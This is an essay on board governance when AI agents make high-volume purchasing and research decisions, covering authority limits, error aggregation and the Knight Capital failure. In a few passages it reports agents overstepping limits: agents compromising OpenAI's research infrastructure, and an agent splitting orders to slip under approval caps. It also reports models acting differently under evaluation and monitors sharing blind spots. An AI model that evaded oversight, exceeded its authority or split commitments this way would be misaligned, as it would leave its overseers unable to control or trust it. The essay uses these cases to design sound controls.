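# Quarterly Boards and Continuous AI Decision-Making in Companies

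## How a part-time board governs a full-time company

A board of directors is legally responsible for a company. It appoints and oversees the executives, but most directors do not work at the company, and the board meets only a few times a year. Between meetings, management (the executives and their staff, with the systems they use) runs the business under rules the board has approved. These rules limit what each person may commit the company to, specify which decisions must go to someone more senior, and set out how to handle recurring decisions.

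Boards developed these rules for human employees. Companies now also delegate decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as placing orders or changing prices, as well as give advice. An agent can make thousands of decisions between board meetings, and it is an open question whether the old rules still constrain an agent working at that pace.

A hypothetical manufacturer has an AI purchasing agent that makes 4,000 purchases each working day, at an average of $2,000 each, or $8 million a day. The agent may not spend more than $10,000 on any one purchase, and the board must approve any single commitment above $5 million. Over a quarter of 63 working days, the agent makes 252,000 purchases worth $504 million. That total is about a hundred times the board's approval threshold, but no single purchase needs the board's approval. Even if the agent never exceeds its limit,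 the directors may have had no say in how it spent half a billion dollars, beyond whatever budget they approved at the start of the year.

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, found that directors see AI as the leading challenge to their boards' capabilities and that boards are still working out what information they need to oversee it.

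### What the board keeps and what it hands over

The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025), which publishes a yearly index of board practice at the large US companies in the S&P 500, describes a board's purpose as much the same now as forty years ago. Directors oversee and advise management, guide long-term strategy, plan for the chief executive's succession, monitor risk and legal compliance, and look after the company's reputation. Very little of this work involves individual transactions. The exceptions are reserved matters, the decisions a board keeps for itself, such as buying another company or issuing new shares.

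Management handles what the board does not. Deloitte's *Evolving lines of responsibility between the board and management* (2024) says that managers manage and the board oversees. It adds that investors and regulators increasingly expect boards to involve themselves in matters once left to management, which may blur the line between the two roles. Companies still have to draw that line, and *Delegated Authority*, a 2025 guide that the law firm Sidley Austin wrote for the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), helps directors separate what they decide from what they oversee and what they only advise on.

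Under company law, a board can delegate the running of the business while remaining responsible for it, and in practice it has little choice. The average S&P 500 board has 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 are independent, roughly meaning they have no job with the company and no other material tie to it. At 65% of the companies, the chief executive is the only director who is not independent. Independence makes it easier for directors to judge the executives and, if necessary, dismiss them, but it also means that directors learn about the company mainly from what the executives present to them.

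Independent directors also have other commitments. They sit on an average of 2.1 public company boards, and about a quarter sit on three or four. Boards recruit directors more for their experience than for the time they have available. Spencer Stuart (2026) found that 37% of the independent directors who joined S&P 500 boards in 2026 were current or former chief executives.

The people nearest to a supplier or a machine usually know most about it, and passing that knowledge to the top of a company gets harder as the company grows. A board of ten outsiders could not learn enough about each purchase to improve on the buyer's choice, and production would stop while they tried. But they can reasonably judge a quarter's results, a strategy or a chief executive. Listed US companies have long published their results every three months, which gave boards a regular occasion to do so.

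### How often boards meet

"Quarterly" is shorthand for a fairly wide range of meeting schedules. Spencer Stuart's 2025 index uses annual shareholder filings that 488 companies made between May 2024 and April 2025. Their boards met 7.1 times a year on average, or about once every seven weeks.

| S&P 500 meetings per year | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board, average | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
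| Full board, median | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Audit committee, average | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Compensation committee, average | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Nominating committee, average | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Boards meet less often than they did a decade ago, and the drop in the latest year was the sharpest in the table. In the 2025 figures, 32% of boards met five times or fewer, up from 29% a year earlier. The share that met ten times or more fell from 20% to 14%.

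The number of board meetings varies widely between companies. Berkshire Hathaway's board met twice, Nvidia's four times, and the boards of Amazon, Walmart and the logistics company C.H. Robinson five times each. Some big banks' boards met far more often, with 21 meetings at Bank of America, 26 at Citigroup and 28 at Goldman Sachs. (Spencer Stuart's text gives 28 as the maximum, but its company listing has 30 for the pipeline operator ONEOK.) These counts include special and telephone meetings. A takeover bid or the sudden loss of a chief executive can add many of these in a single year, so a high count is weak evidence that a board supervises ordinary business more closely.

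If the invented company's board met as often as the average board, about 35 working days would pass between meetings, and the purchasing agent would make about 140,000 purchases in that time. With four meetings a year, the agent makes 252,000 purchases between meetings.

Committees give directors more contact with management. A committee is a small group of directors who take on part of the board's work and report back to the rest. The New York Stock Exchange requires three: one for auditing the accounts, one for executive pay, and one for nominating directors and overseeing governance. The average S&P 500 board has 4.1 committees. Smaller companies have fewer, and *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones, 2025) reports that nearly half of the companies in the broader Russell 3000 index have three or fewer.

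At the average large company, the full board and its three core committees together hold about 25 meetings a year, or one a fortnight. That figure overstates how closely directors watch any particular system, because the pay committee will not be looking at purchasing software, and committees often meet on the same day as the board or the day before. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, according to a briefing on the 2026 season of shareholder meetings by the accounting firm EY (2026). Most companies have added AI and cybersecurity to the work of an existing committee, usually audit. The purchasing agent would probably also be assigned to the audit committee, which meets about every six and a half weeks and already has to review the accounts.

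### What directors can do between meetings

Directors do not have to wait for the next date in the diary. They have several ways to act sooner.

- They can hold a special meeting. Under most companies' bylaws the chair, the chief executive or a certain number of directors can call one, often at a day or two's notice, and directors can join by telephone or video. Spencer Stuart's average of 7.1 already includes these.
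- They can act by written consent, approving a decision by signature or email without meeting at all. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, every director has to agree, so a single doubtful director is enough to force a meeting.
- A committee can act within the powers that the board has given it. Some boards have an executive committee for just this purpose, a few directors who can decide urgent matters on behalf of the rest. It is going out of fashion. Spencer Stuart found one at 24% of S&P 500 companies in 2025, against 34% in 2015, and Tonello and colleagues link the decline to boards' moving more decisions to the full board.
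- The chief executive can call the chair, who can offer a view, alert other directors or arrange a meeting. The chair alone usually cannot approve something that belongs to the whole board. At 39% of S&P 500 companies the chief executive is also the chair, and there the call that matters goes to the lead independent director, if the board has one.

Informal contact between chief executives and their boards seems to be increasing. In a 2024 study that Spencer Stuart cites, 63% of chief executives said they were communicating with their boards more often, and 33% said they were holding more one-to-one meetings with their chairs.

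A board can act quickly by any of these routes once it knows it needs to. But someone must first notice a problem, decide it is serious enough for the directors, and contact them. None of the invented company's 4,000 daily purchases automatically triggers those steps.

### The three tools

Management therefore handles most business between meetings under permission the board gave earlier. The main document is the delegation of authority, which lets management decide certain matters without asking the board. EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency* describes a study, published in 2025, of more than 200 members of the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association. Nearly 90% said their companies had such a policy. The sample probably overrepresents companies that are careful about formal documentation, so the share among all companies may be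 lower.

Most organisations in the study start with the board's powers and work down through management. Just over half of respondents preferred to have both a memo explaining the rules and a matrix, which is a table of who may approve what. The invented company's matrix for purchases might look like this.

| Who decides | Largest single purchase without approval from above |
|---|---|
| Buyer or purchasing agent | $10,000 |
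| Plant manager | $250,000 |
| Head of operations | $1 million |
| Chief executive | $5 million |
| Board | No limit |

Each figure is an authority limit, the largest commitment that a given person or system may make without approval from above. If a pump fails, the plant manager can order a $40,000 replacement the same afternoon without asking anyone, because the price is well under the manager's $250,000 limit. Every limit in the matrix applies to one purchase at a time.

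An escalation threshold is the value or event at which a matter must go to a higher level. Suppose the same plant manager now wants a new press line for $7 million. She sends a written case to the head of operations, who questions the sales forecast and asks for a second quote. The revised proposal goes to the chief executive, who cannot approve it either and puts it on the agenda for the next board meeting. By the time the directors read it, three people have examined and endorsed the purchase. For spending, the threshold is usually the limit of each person's authority. A threshold can also be an event, such as a death at the plant, which would go to the board whatever it cost.

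A pre-approved policy is a rule that the board adopts so that later decisions within it need no fresh approval. For example, the board agrees once that the company's treasurer may put spare cash into government bonds that mature within a year. She then buys bonds most weeks, sometimes for more than $5 million at a time, without asking the board again, and the directors see a summary.

### What the tools took for granted

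These arrangements depended on some facts about people that rarely appear in the written policies.

The size of a decision was a reasonable guide to its importance. Large decisions were few and hard to miss, because a $7 million press line needed engineers, visits to suppliers, factory space and a line in the budget. If a handful of such proposals reached the board each quarter, the directors could read every one. Small decisions were far more numerous, but the board could safely ignore them individually, since a buyer with a $10,000 limit could not do much harm with a single purchase.

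People also take time to act. If a human buyer handles 40 orders a day, the invented company would need 100 buyers to match its purchasing agent. A department that size has supervisors, a payroll and a budget that someone has to defend each year, so the directors would know it existed. A single buyer who started choosing badly would make a few dozen bad purchases a day, and a colleague, a supplier or the accounts department would have some chance of noticing before the total grew. The seven-week gap between board meetings mattered less when a mistake took about that long to become expensive.

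A person who is unsure usually asks. Say a buyer receives a $9,000 invoice from a familiar supplier, with new bank details on it. The amount is within the buyer's limit, and nothing in the matrix requires a second opinion. Most buyers would still call the supplier or ask a supervisor, because the invoice looked odd or because they could lose their job over a mistake.

Companies seem to have relied heavily on that habit. In EY's study, 49% of respondents had no formal materiality policy, a written rule for what counts as significant. Only 40% said their companies regularly trained staff on changes to the delegation of authority, and some reported trouble tracking and enforcing it. An employee who has never read the policy can still sense that a purchase is unusual and ask someone who has.

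## What changes when AI systems make the decisions

Whether anyone still asks about an odd invoice depends on how much a company lets its AI system do alone. The system can advise a person who decides, prepare a decision for a person to sign off, or act by itself within limits that people set in advance. The invented manufacturer could run its purchasing in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | What happens with a purchase | How a bad purchase gets through |
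|---|---|---|
| AI advises | The system compares suppliers, and a buyer picks one and places the order | The buyer chooses badly, with or without the system's help |
| AI proposes | The system drafts the order, and a buyer approves or rejects it | The buyer misses the mistake |
| AI acts alone within bounds | The system places any order up to $10,000 | No automatic control stops it |

The same software can often work under all three arrangements. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) inside software that lets it plan a step, take it, observe the result and repeat. That surrounding software can include checkpoints where the agent waits for someone's approval. If an engineer removes a checkpoint, an agent that used to propose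 orders starts placing them, even though its model and job haven't changed.

Sign-off is hard to keep up at high volume. At one minute each, checking the agent's 4,000 daily purchases would take 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. The agent would also spend much of its time waiting for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, agents waiting for a person account for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Removing all of that waiting would make a session run five times as fast.

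*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) argues that this creates steady pressure to drop the human step. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so the more of it a company automates, the more each remaining person holds it up. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and is about AI laboratories, but a purchasing manager whose eight clerks approve nearly everything would probably reach the same conclusion.

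People may also approve what they see without forming their own view. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned each AI agent an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, a signature on an AI system's proposal is weaker evidence of a human decision than it seems.

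### What companies report

AI laboratories are the best-documented case because they use many agents in their own work and publish counts. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues take from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees, so it was running roughly eight agents per employee. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents spent six hours in interactive sessions that month for every hour employees worked.

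Until June 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used less AI agent time than human time. By mid-August it used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and by November it used 5.7. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday.

An agent's running time is a poor guide to how much it decides, since it may spend much of that time waiting. A count of decisions is more direct. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026, and that its monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000. The blocked share is not an error rate, because a monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. A billion decisions a month is about 32 million a day, or 8,000 times the pace of the invented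 company's purchasing agent.

Most of those decisions were presumably small, such as which file to open or which test to run, and no director would want to hear about them. But 3,500 people could not have approved a billion decisions in a month, so these agents take individual steps without human approval.

An agent can take hundreds of steps without asking and still need a person's approval for the result. Anthropic rates how automated its AI research and development is, and in August it put 26% of the work at the level "AI leads", up from under 1% in February. At that level, an agent does most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise it, correct it and approve its output. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, "AI collaborates", where agents do large pieces under close direction and people still make the decisions. Anthropic found no category of this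 work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

People also still make the largest decisions. OpenAI reports that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Pistillo and colleagues, who are generally alarmed by how much these companies delegate, agree that the consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control. They name chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policy, and safety committees as the decision-makers. Most of these are managers, so human control of a decision does not mean that the board makes it.

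This could change quickly. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) traces Anthropic's scale to a concern that, as work moves from "collaborates" to "leads", AI systems may start to settle larger questions, such as the direction of research. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions but, as of November, had not said which. Pistillo and colleagues write that the leading companies expect agents to develop their own successors, without people, between 2027 and 2028. That is a forecast, and OpenAI has said that it does not yet know how to do this safely. Analysts' forecasts of how many agents companies will run deserve the same caution, and the number of agents would not show how many act alone.

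Surveys cover more companies in less depth. Anthropic and its partner Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, and 57% said their organisations used agents for work beyond single-step automation. Anthropic sells agents, and technical leaders are probably keener on them than most managers. The figure also doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of authority, so it could include both a company whose agent drafts replies to customers and one whose agent pays insurance claims.

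The laboratories are unusual companies, too. Their main product is software, and a computer can often check software within minutes by running it. Reid and colleagues think this is why agents have advanced fastest there, and that agents struggle most where checking needs an expert or where an early mistake affects every later step. In purchasing, a company can check a price the same day, but it may not learn for a year that it chose an unreliable supplier. The laboratories probably show what a company can delegate if it reorganises itself around agents, but they are a weaker guide to what a manufacturer has already delegated.

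### The objection that nothing has changed

An experienced director might say that boards should be able to oversee AI agents the same way they have long overseen staff and software. A department of a hundred human buyers would have made just as many purchases, and the board would not have seen those either. Computer programs were reordering stock, approving card payments and changing air fares long before language models existed. Directors never reviewed these decisions one at a time. They approved a budget, appointed executives, asked auditors whether the controls worked, and looked at the totals.

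The number of decisions AI agents make changes nothing by itself, since the board's approval threshold would also have missed a human department's small orders. The agents' basic design has precedents too. Reid and colleagues point out that chess programs, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also act, observe the result and act again. If agents do strain a board's arrangements in new ways, the cause must be something other than volume. The usual explanations are that agents work fast, that they are copies of one another, that they make judgements people used to make, and that neither dismissal nor a lawsuit deters them.

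### Speed and identical copies

An agent's speed matters because people take time to respond, even when they respond well. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed and Pistillo and colleagues retell, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. Most companies would be pleased to handle a problem that fast. If the invented company took as long, and its agent worked an eight-hour day, the agent would place 1,400 more orders, worth $2.8 million, before anyone stopped it, while a single human buyer would place 14 in the same time.

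Overseeing AI agents by reading everything they produce would take too much time. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees there have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and the share of their interactive Claude sessions spent on this kind of work has risen from 10% to 22%.

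Before AI agents, trading programs already placed orders in fractions of a second, far faster than any AI purchasing agent, and companies learned to limit them with automatic stops. A control that halts purchasing when the day's spending passes $10 million would work as well on an AI agent as on an older program. Speed is a difference of degree that makes some familiar controls more urgent and rules out those that depend on a person noticing a problem in time.

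The 1,400 orders also depend on the agent repeating its mistake. A hundred buyers could place as many in about the same three hours, but they would be unlikely to all fall for the same false invoice, because some would have met the supplier and some would be more suspicious than others. When one model makes every decision, a weakness in it can affect all of them, so errors may add up instead of partly cancelling out as they would across a department.

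A supplier could exploit this if it discovered that the agent accepts higher prices when a quote includes the words "limited availability". In a human department, the phrase might work on one gullible buyer, and the supplier would still have to deal with the other 99. But the supplier can use it in every quote it sends the agent, and can share it with other suppliers.

Having a second AI system check the first may not restore the variety. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch. Shared blind spots are more likely if the company buys both systems from the same developer, as it may well do for convenience.

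Copying is another difference of degree. People's mistakes are correlated too, since buyers read the same manual, answer to the same manager and earn the same bonus for cutting costs. Copies of a language model also don't always behave alike. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's output, and that a model may succeed at a task once and fail when it tries again. Two copies of the agent might well treat the same invoice differently. Ordinary software is more uniform, because a faulty formula produces the same wrong answer every time. Copying is therefore a bigger change for a company that replaces a department of people than for one that replaces an old program, where the difference is small.

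### Judgement with nothing to lose

Older purchasing software used little judgement. A typical rule might be to order 500 bolts from a named supplier whenever stock fell below 200. Someone chose those numbers, and a manager or auditor could read the rule and predict what the program would do. An AI agent might instead have instructions to keep the plant supplied at reasonable cost. It then has to decide what counts as reasonable, whether a new supplier is trustworthy, and whether to accept a substitute part. Managers could not have approved those answers in advance because nobody had written them down.

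How much judgement has moved from people to AI systems depends on the kind of judgement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of those about how to do it. OpenAI similarly found that high-level planning was a minimal part of its agents' output. In purchasing, though, "how" covers a great deal. A board that approves a budget for spare parts has decided only very loosely what to buy, and the supplier, price and terms are all chosen later.

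Anthropic has tested this kind of discretion on a small scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked, and failed to notice that customers were exploiting it. The machine lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system gave away a games console, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

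These trials involved small sums, and the models have improved since. They are still useful because a limit on each purchase would not catch mistakes like ordering the fish, which were cheap. An ordinary stock program would not have ordered them because no one would have put them on its list, and most human shopkeepers would have asked somebody first.

An agent's good performance on one task also doesn't reliably predict how it will do on the next. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A manager who has watched a buyer for a year has a fair idea of what else that buyer can handle, but a company may have to test an agent separately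 on each new duty.

Moving judgement into the system is a fundamental change from ordinary software, because the people who approve an agent can no longer inspect its decisions in advance, even in principle. They can inspect only its instructions, its limits and a sample of its past behaviour. The change from relying on staff is smaller, because companies have always let buyers use their judgement, though they could do so partly because buyers had something to lose.

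A buyer who takes a bribe risks a job, a reputation and perhaps a prison sentence. An AI agent has no salary, savings or career to lose. The threat of dismissal makes people more careful, but there is little reason to think the threat of being switched off does the same for an agent. Punishment could not deter ordinary software either, but that mattered little because such software had no discretion to abuse.

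Deterrence was never perfect with people, and AI agents may need less of it in some respects, because a purchasing agent has no gambling debts or relatives to favor. The company can also retrain the agent, rewrite its instructions or remove its access to the bank account faster than it could reform a department. The people who install and supervise the agent still have jobs to lose and, in some cases, legal duties. But they are a step further from each decision than a human buyer was, and they may not know that anything has gone wrong until the errors have added up to a large sum.

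A company also cannot assume that an agent will keep to its limits just because it has no motive to break them. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure without any prospect of personal gain. OpenAI then changed the agents' surroundings by restricting what they could reach and expanding its monitoring. Testing helps less than it might because AI models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently as a result, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Employees also behave better when their boss is present, but they know the boss may find out what they do at other times.

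The loss of deterrence is therefore a difference in kind wherever an agent takes over decisions that call for judgement. The director's objection rests on two precedents, staff and software, each with a safeguard the other lacked. Staff had discretion, but they worked slowly, made varied mistakes and could lose their jobs. Software was fast and uniform, but it followed rules that someone could read beforehand. The purchasing agent has a buyer's discretion and works at closer to a program's speed, and neither safeguard comes with it automatically. The invented company's approval matrix puts "buyer or purchasing agent" on a single line, with the same $10,000 limit for both.

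## Limits on what may be decided without approval

The $10,000 limit that buyers share with the purchasing agent would normally be one cell in a much larger table called an authority matrix. The rows are kinds of decision, the columns are ranks, and each cell holds the largest amount that someone of that rank may approve. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, describes the usual method, which is to list the types of goods and services a company buys and split each type into dollar bands by rank. A fuller version of the invented company's matrix might look like this.

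| Kind of decision | Buyer or purchasing agent | Plant manager | Head of operations | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase within the budget | $10,000 | $250,000 | $1 million | $5 million | No limit |
| Purchase outside the budget | None | $25,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | No limit |
| Lease, counted over its full term | None | $100,000 | $500,000 | $5 million | No limit |
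| Settling a lawsuit | None | None | None | $250,000 | No limit |
| Buying another company | None | None | None | None | No limit |

An employee finds the row for the type of commitment in the approval table and reads across to the first limit that covers the amount. Who must approve depends on both the limits and how the company counts the amount. Suppose a plant manager wants to lease forklifts at $3,000 a month for four years. Each payment is small, but the lease commits the company to $144,000, so the head of operations has to approve it.

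Real matrices can be far more detailed. The *Scheme of Financial Delegation* of Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board, the public body that runs hospitals in north Wales, covers more than a dozen kinds of decision and dozens of job titles. A ward manager may approve £1,000 of general spending, while the board must approve spending of £1 million or more, or £500,000 or more for outside consultants. The scheme specifies that "up to £50k" includes exactly £50,000, while "below £1m" excludes £1 million. People seldom need that much precision, but a program needs a rule for an order of exactly $10,000.

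Approval limits vary widely between companies. NeuGroup's *Spend Authorization Limits for CFOs and CEOs* (2023) collects anonymous answers from finance executives. At one company, vice-presidents outside finance could approve up to $250,000, while at another every vice-president could approve $1 million. The second company, with revenue below $5 billion, sent expenses to its board only if they individually exceeded $25 million. An executive at a third company warned that low limits can create a bottleneck at the top.

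### Whose authority an agent uses

An AI agent is not a legal person, so any authority it uses has to come from the company or someone in it. US law has long allowed for contracts made by software. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* traces the legal basis to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, and to the federal E-SIGN Act. If the purchasing agent orders 50 pumps, the supplier can probably hold the company to the order.

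*Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, recommends giving AI agents role descriptions and authority matrices equivalent to those for staff. An agent that only drafts orders could have a limit of zero. The Welsh health board already sets a £0 limit in its ordering system for some finance officers, because they review spending and a budget manager approves it.

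Alternatively, a manager can delegate part of their authority to the agent. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a system for checking who may approve what, gives the example of a manager, Jane, who delegates payments to an agent. She names the approved suppliers, sets limits of $5,000 and $25,000, and forbids the agent to pass its authority on. The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice alone. For an invoice it may not pay alone, it can only send Jane a proposal, and above $25,000 a second person must also approve. Jane's approval covers that one payment and leaves the agent's limits unchanged, so repeated exceptions cannot gradually raise a limit without anyone deciding to raise it.

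People could exceed their own spending limits by making requests through an agent that has more authority than they do. For example, an office assistant who may spend $1,000 might ask the purchasing agent for an $8,000 printer, which is within the agent's limit but over hers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits the agent to the authority that both it and the person it acts for have, which here is $1,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the rule to chains in which one agent instructs another, so that authority can shrink at each step but never grow.

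A company can enforce these limits only if its systems can tell the agent apart from the people it works for. If the agent logs in with the head of operations' password, the ordering software will let it spend $1 million. Even with its own account, an agent may need more technical access than its job implies. Evans and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent that can also approve expenses or move money between budgets unless someone explicitly restricts it. Standards for identifying agents and controlling their access are still at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues set out a draft concept for a project at the US standards agency NIST in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

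Suppliers never see the matrix. Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) explains that US law distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which the company gave it, from its apparent authority, which the company's words or conduct led outsiders to believe it had. If the purchasing agent has dealt with a supplier for a year and then agrees to a $15,000 order by email, the company might have to honour it despite the $10,000 limit. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same distinction to promises made by customer-service chatbots. A company is safer if its ordering software cannot send an order above the limit, because the supplier then receives no promise that could be disputed.

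### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent pays 1% too much across the $504 million it spends in a quarter, perhaps because it accepts opening quotes too readily. The average overpayment is $20, too little for anyone to investigate. Over the quarter, the company overpays by $5.04 million, which is more than the chief executive may commit to any single purchase, and gets nothing extra for the money. The agent might still be good value if it replaces a hundred buyers, but the directors would be accepting the overpayment without knowing about it.

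The annual purchasing budget is a familiar aggregate limit, a cap on the total of many decisions. It would expose an agent that spent $600 million instead of $504 million, but probably not one that overpaid by 1%, because the prices of parts can easily move by more than that in an ordinary year.

Other errors go in both directions. The agent might pay too much for some items and too little for others, with an average error of zero and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of $100. Whether these errors cancel out over a quarter depends on whether they are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause. The formula for the spread of the total error is

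variance = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of purchases, σ is the standard deviation of the error on each one, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two purchases. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and if they always move together, it is 1. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of the variance.

The formula adds N variances of σ² and a covariance of ρσ² for every ordered pair of purchases. A quarter contains 252,000 purchases but about 63 billion such pairs, so even a very small correlation can account for most of the total variance.

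| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Standard deviation of the quarter's total error |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 |
| 0.0001 | $260,000 |
| 0.001 | $800,000 |
| 0.01 | $2.5 million |
| 0.1 | $8 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to see in any two purchases. At that level, 1% of the variance comes from something all the purchases share, such as the model's estimate of a fair price. In this example, the shared part shifts every price in the quarter by the same amount, typically $10 up or down. Over 252,000 purchases, $10 each adds up to $2.5 million. If the totals follow a bell curve, the company would overpay by more than $5 million in about one quarter in forty, which would essentially never happen if the errors were independent.

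A department of people would spread this risk. If each of 100 buyers had a similar $10 bias, but their biases were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be about $260,000, a tenth of the agent's. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because people's errors are correlated too.

If the company has a second AI system check each order, the benefit depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that errors on true-or-false-style questions had a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model and about 0.40 between different models. At these correlations, if each system is wrong 30% of the time, a copy would catch only 22% of the first system's errors and a different model would catch 42%, compared with 70% for a checker whose errors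 were unrelated to the first system's.

Those figures come from small, older models on a test built around common misconceptions, which may inflate the correlation. They also measure how often several models fail on the same question, so they cannot be used as ρ for one agent's errors across different purchases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Buying the checker from another developer probably helps, but less than the company might hope.

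### Splitting one commitment into many

A limit on each purchase can also fail when one large commitment is split into many small ones. The $7 million press line that needed the board's approval could be bought as 700 component orders of $10,000 each. A human buyer who placed 40 orders a day would need more than three weeks to place them all, and a colleague would probably ask about it. For the purchasing agent, 700 orders is less than a fifth of a day's work.

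An agent could split an order to get under an approval limit without intending to deceive anyone. If it is told to keep the plant running and the software rejects a $12,000 order, it may find that two $6,000 orders go through. A human buyer who did the same would usually know that it broke the spirit of the rule.

Well-drafted limits cover purchases that are split into smaller orders. The *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026) of Moonpig Group, a British online greeting-card company, requires board approval for commitments above £12 million and counts a series of related commitments as one. The Welsh health board applies its limits to the value of the order or of the whole contract, whichever is higher. A person can usually tell whether two orders are related, but software needs an explicit rule. Adding up all orders to one supplier within 30 days would catch the press line if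 a single firm sold every component, but miss it if the agent used ten. It would also flag routine orders from a regular supplier of bolts every month.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* considers a customer-service agent that could avoid a refund limit by issuing many small credits. It links approval to economic effect, so a person must approve any action that pays out value, whatever the action is called. This works for refunds, but a purchasing agent pays out value with every order, so a person would have to approve every order. For purchasing, it is more practical to keep a running total of the agent's spending and require approval when it passes a limit.

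A spending limit has to cover all of a company's agents combined. If the company runs ten copies of an agent, each with its own $10 million daily cap, it has authorised $100 million a day. *AESP* (2026) proposes a payment system in which an AI agent can create others only by giving them part of its own remaining budget. The system also deducts whatever they spend from the parent agent's budget, so together the agents cannot exceed the original limit.

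### Knight Capital

The best-documented failure of this kind happened before AI agents existed. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it received 212 small orders from customers, and its software turned them into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. The account that follows comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings of the commission (SEC).

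Knight's order router took each customer's order, divided it into smaller ones, and sent those to the exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, so that server ran an old program that no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded. After filling a customer's order, the server kept sending more orders to the exchanges. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

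The average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115, so no practical limit on a single trade would have prevented the loss. Knight had a control that kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the total positions in the internal account where the unwanted shares built up. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic stop, so the router kept trading.

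Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened. The screen did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already to see that the account had exceeded one. It also sent no automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. (Even a clear warning may not be enough. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode on-screen warnings.) While looking for the cause, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

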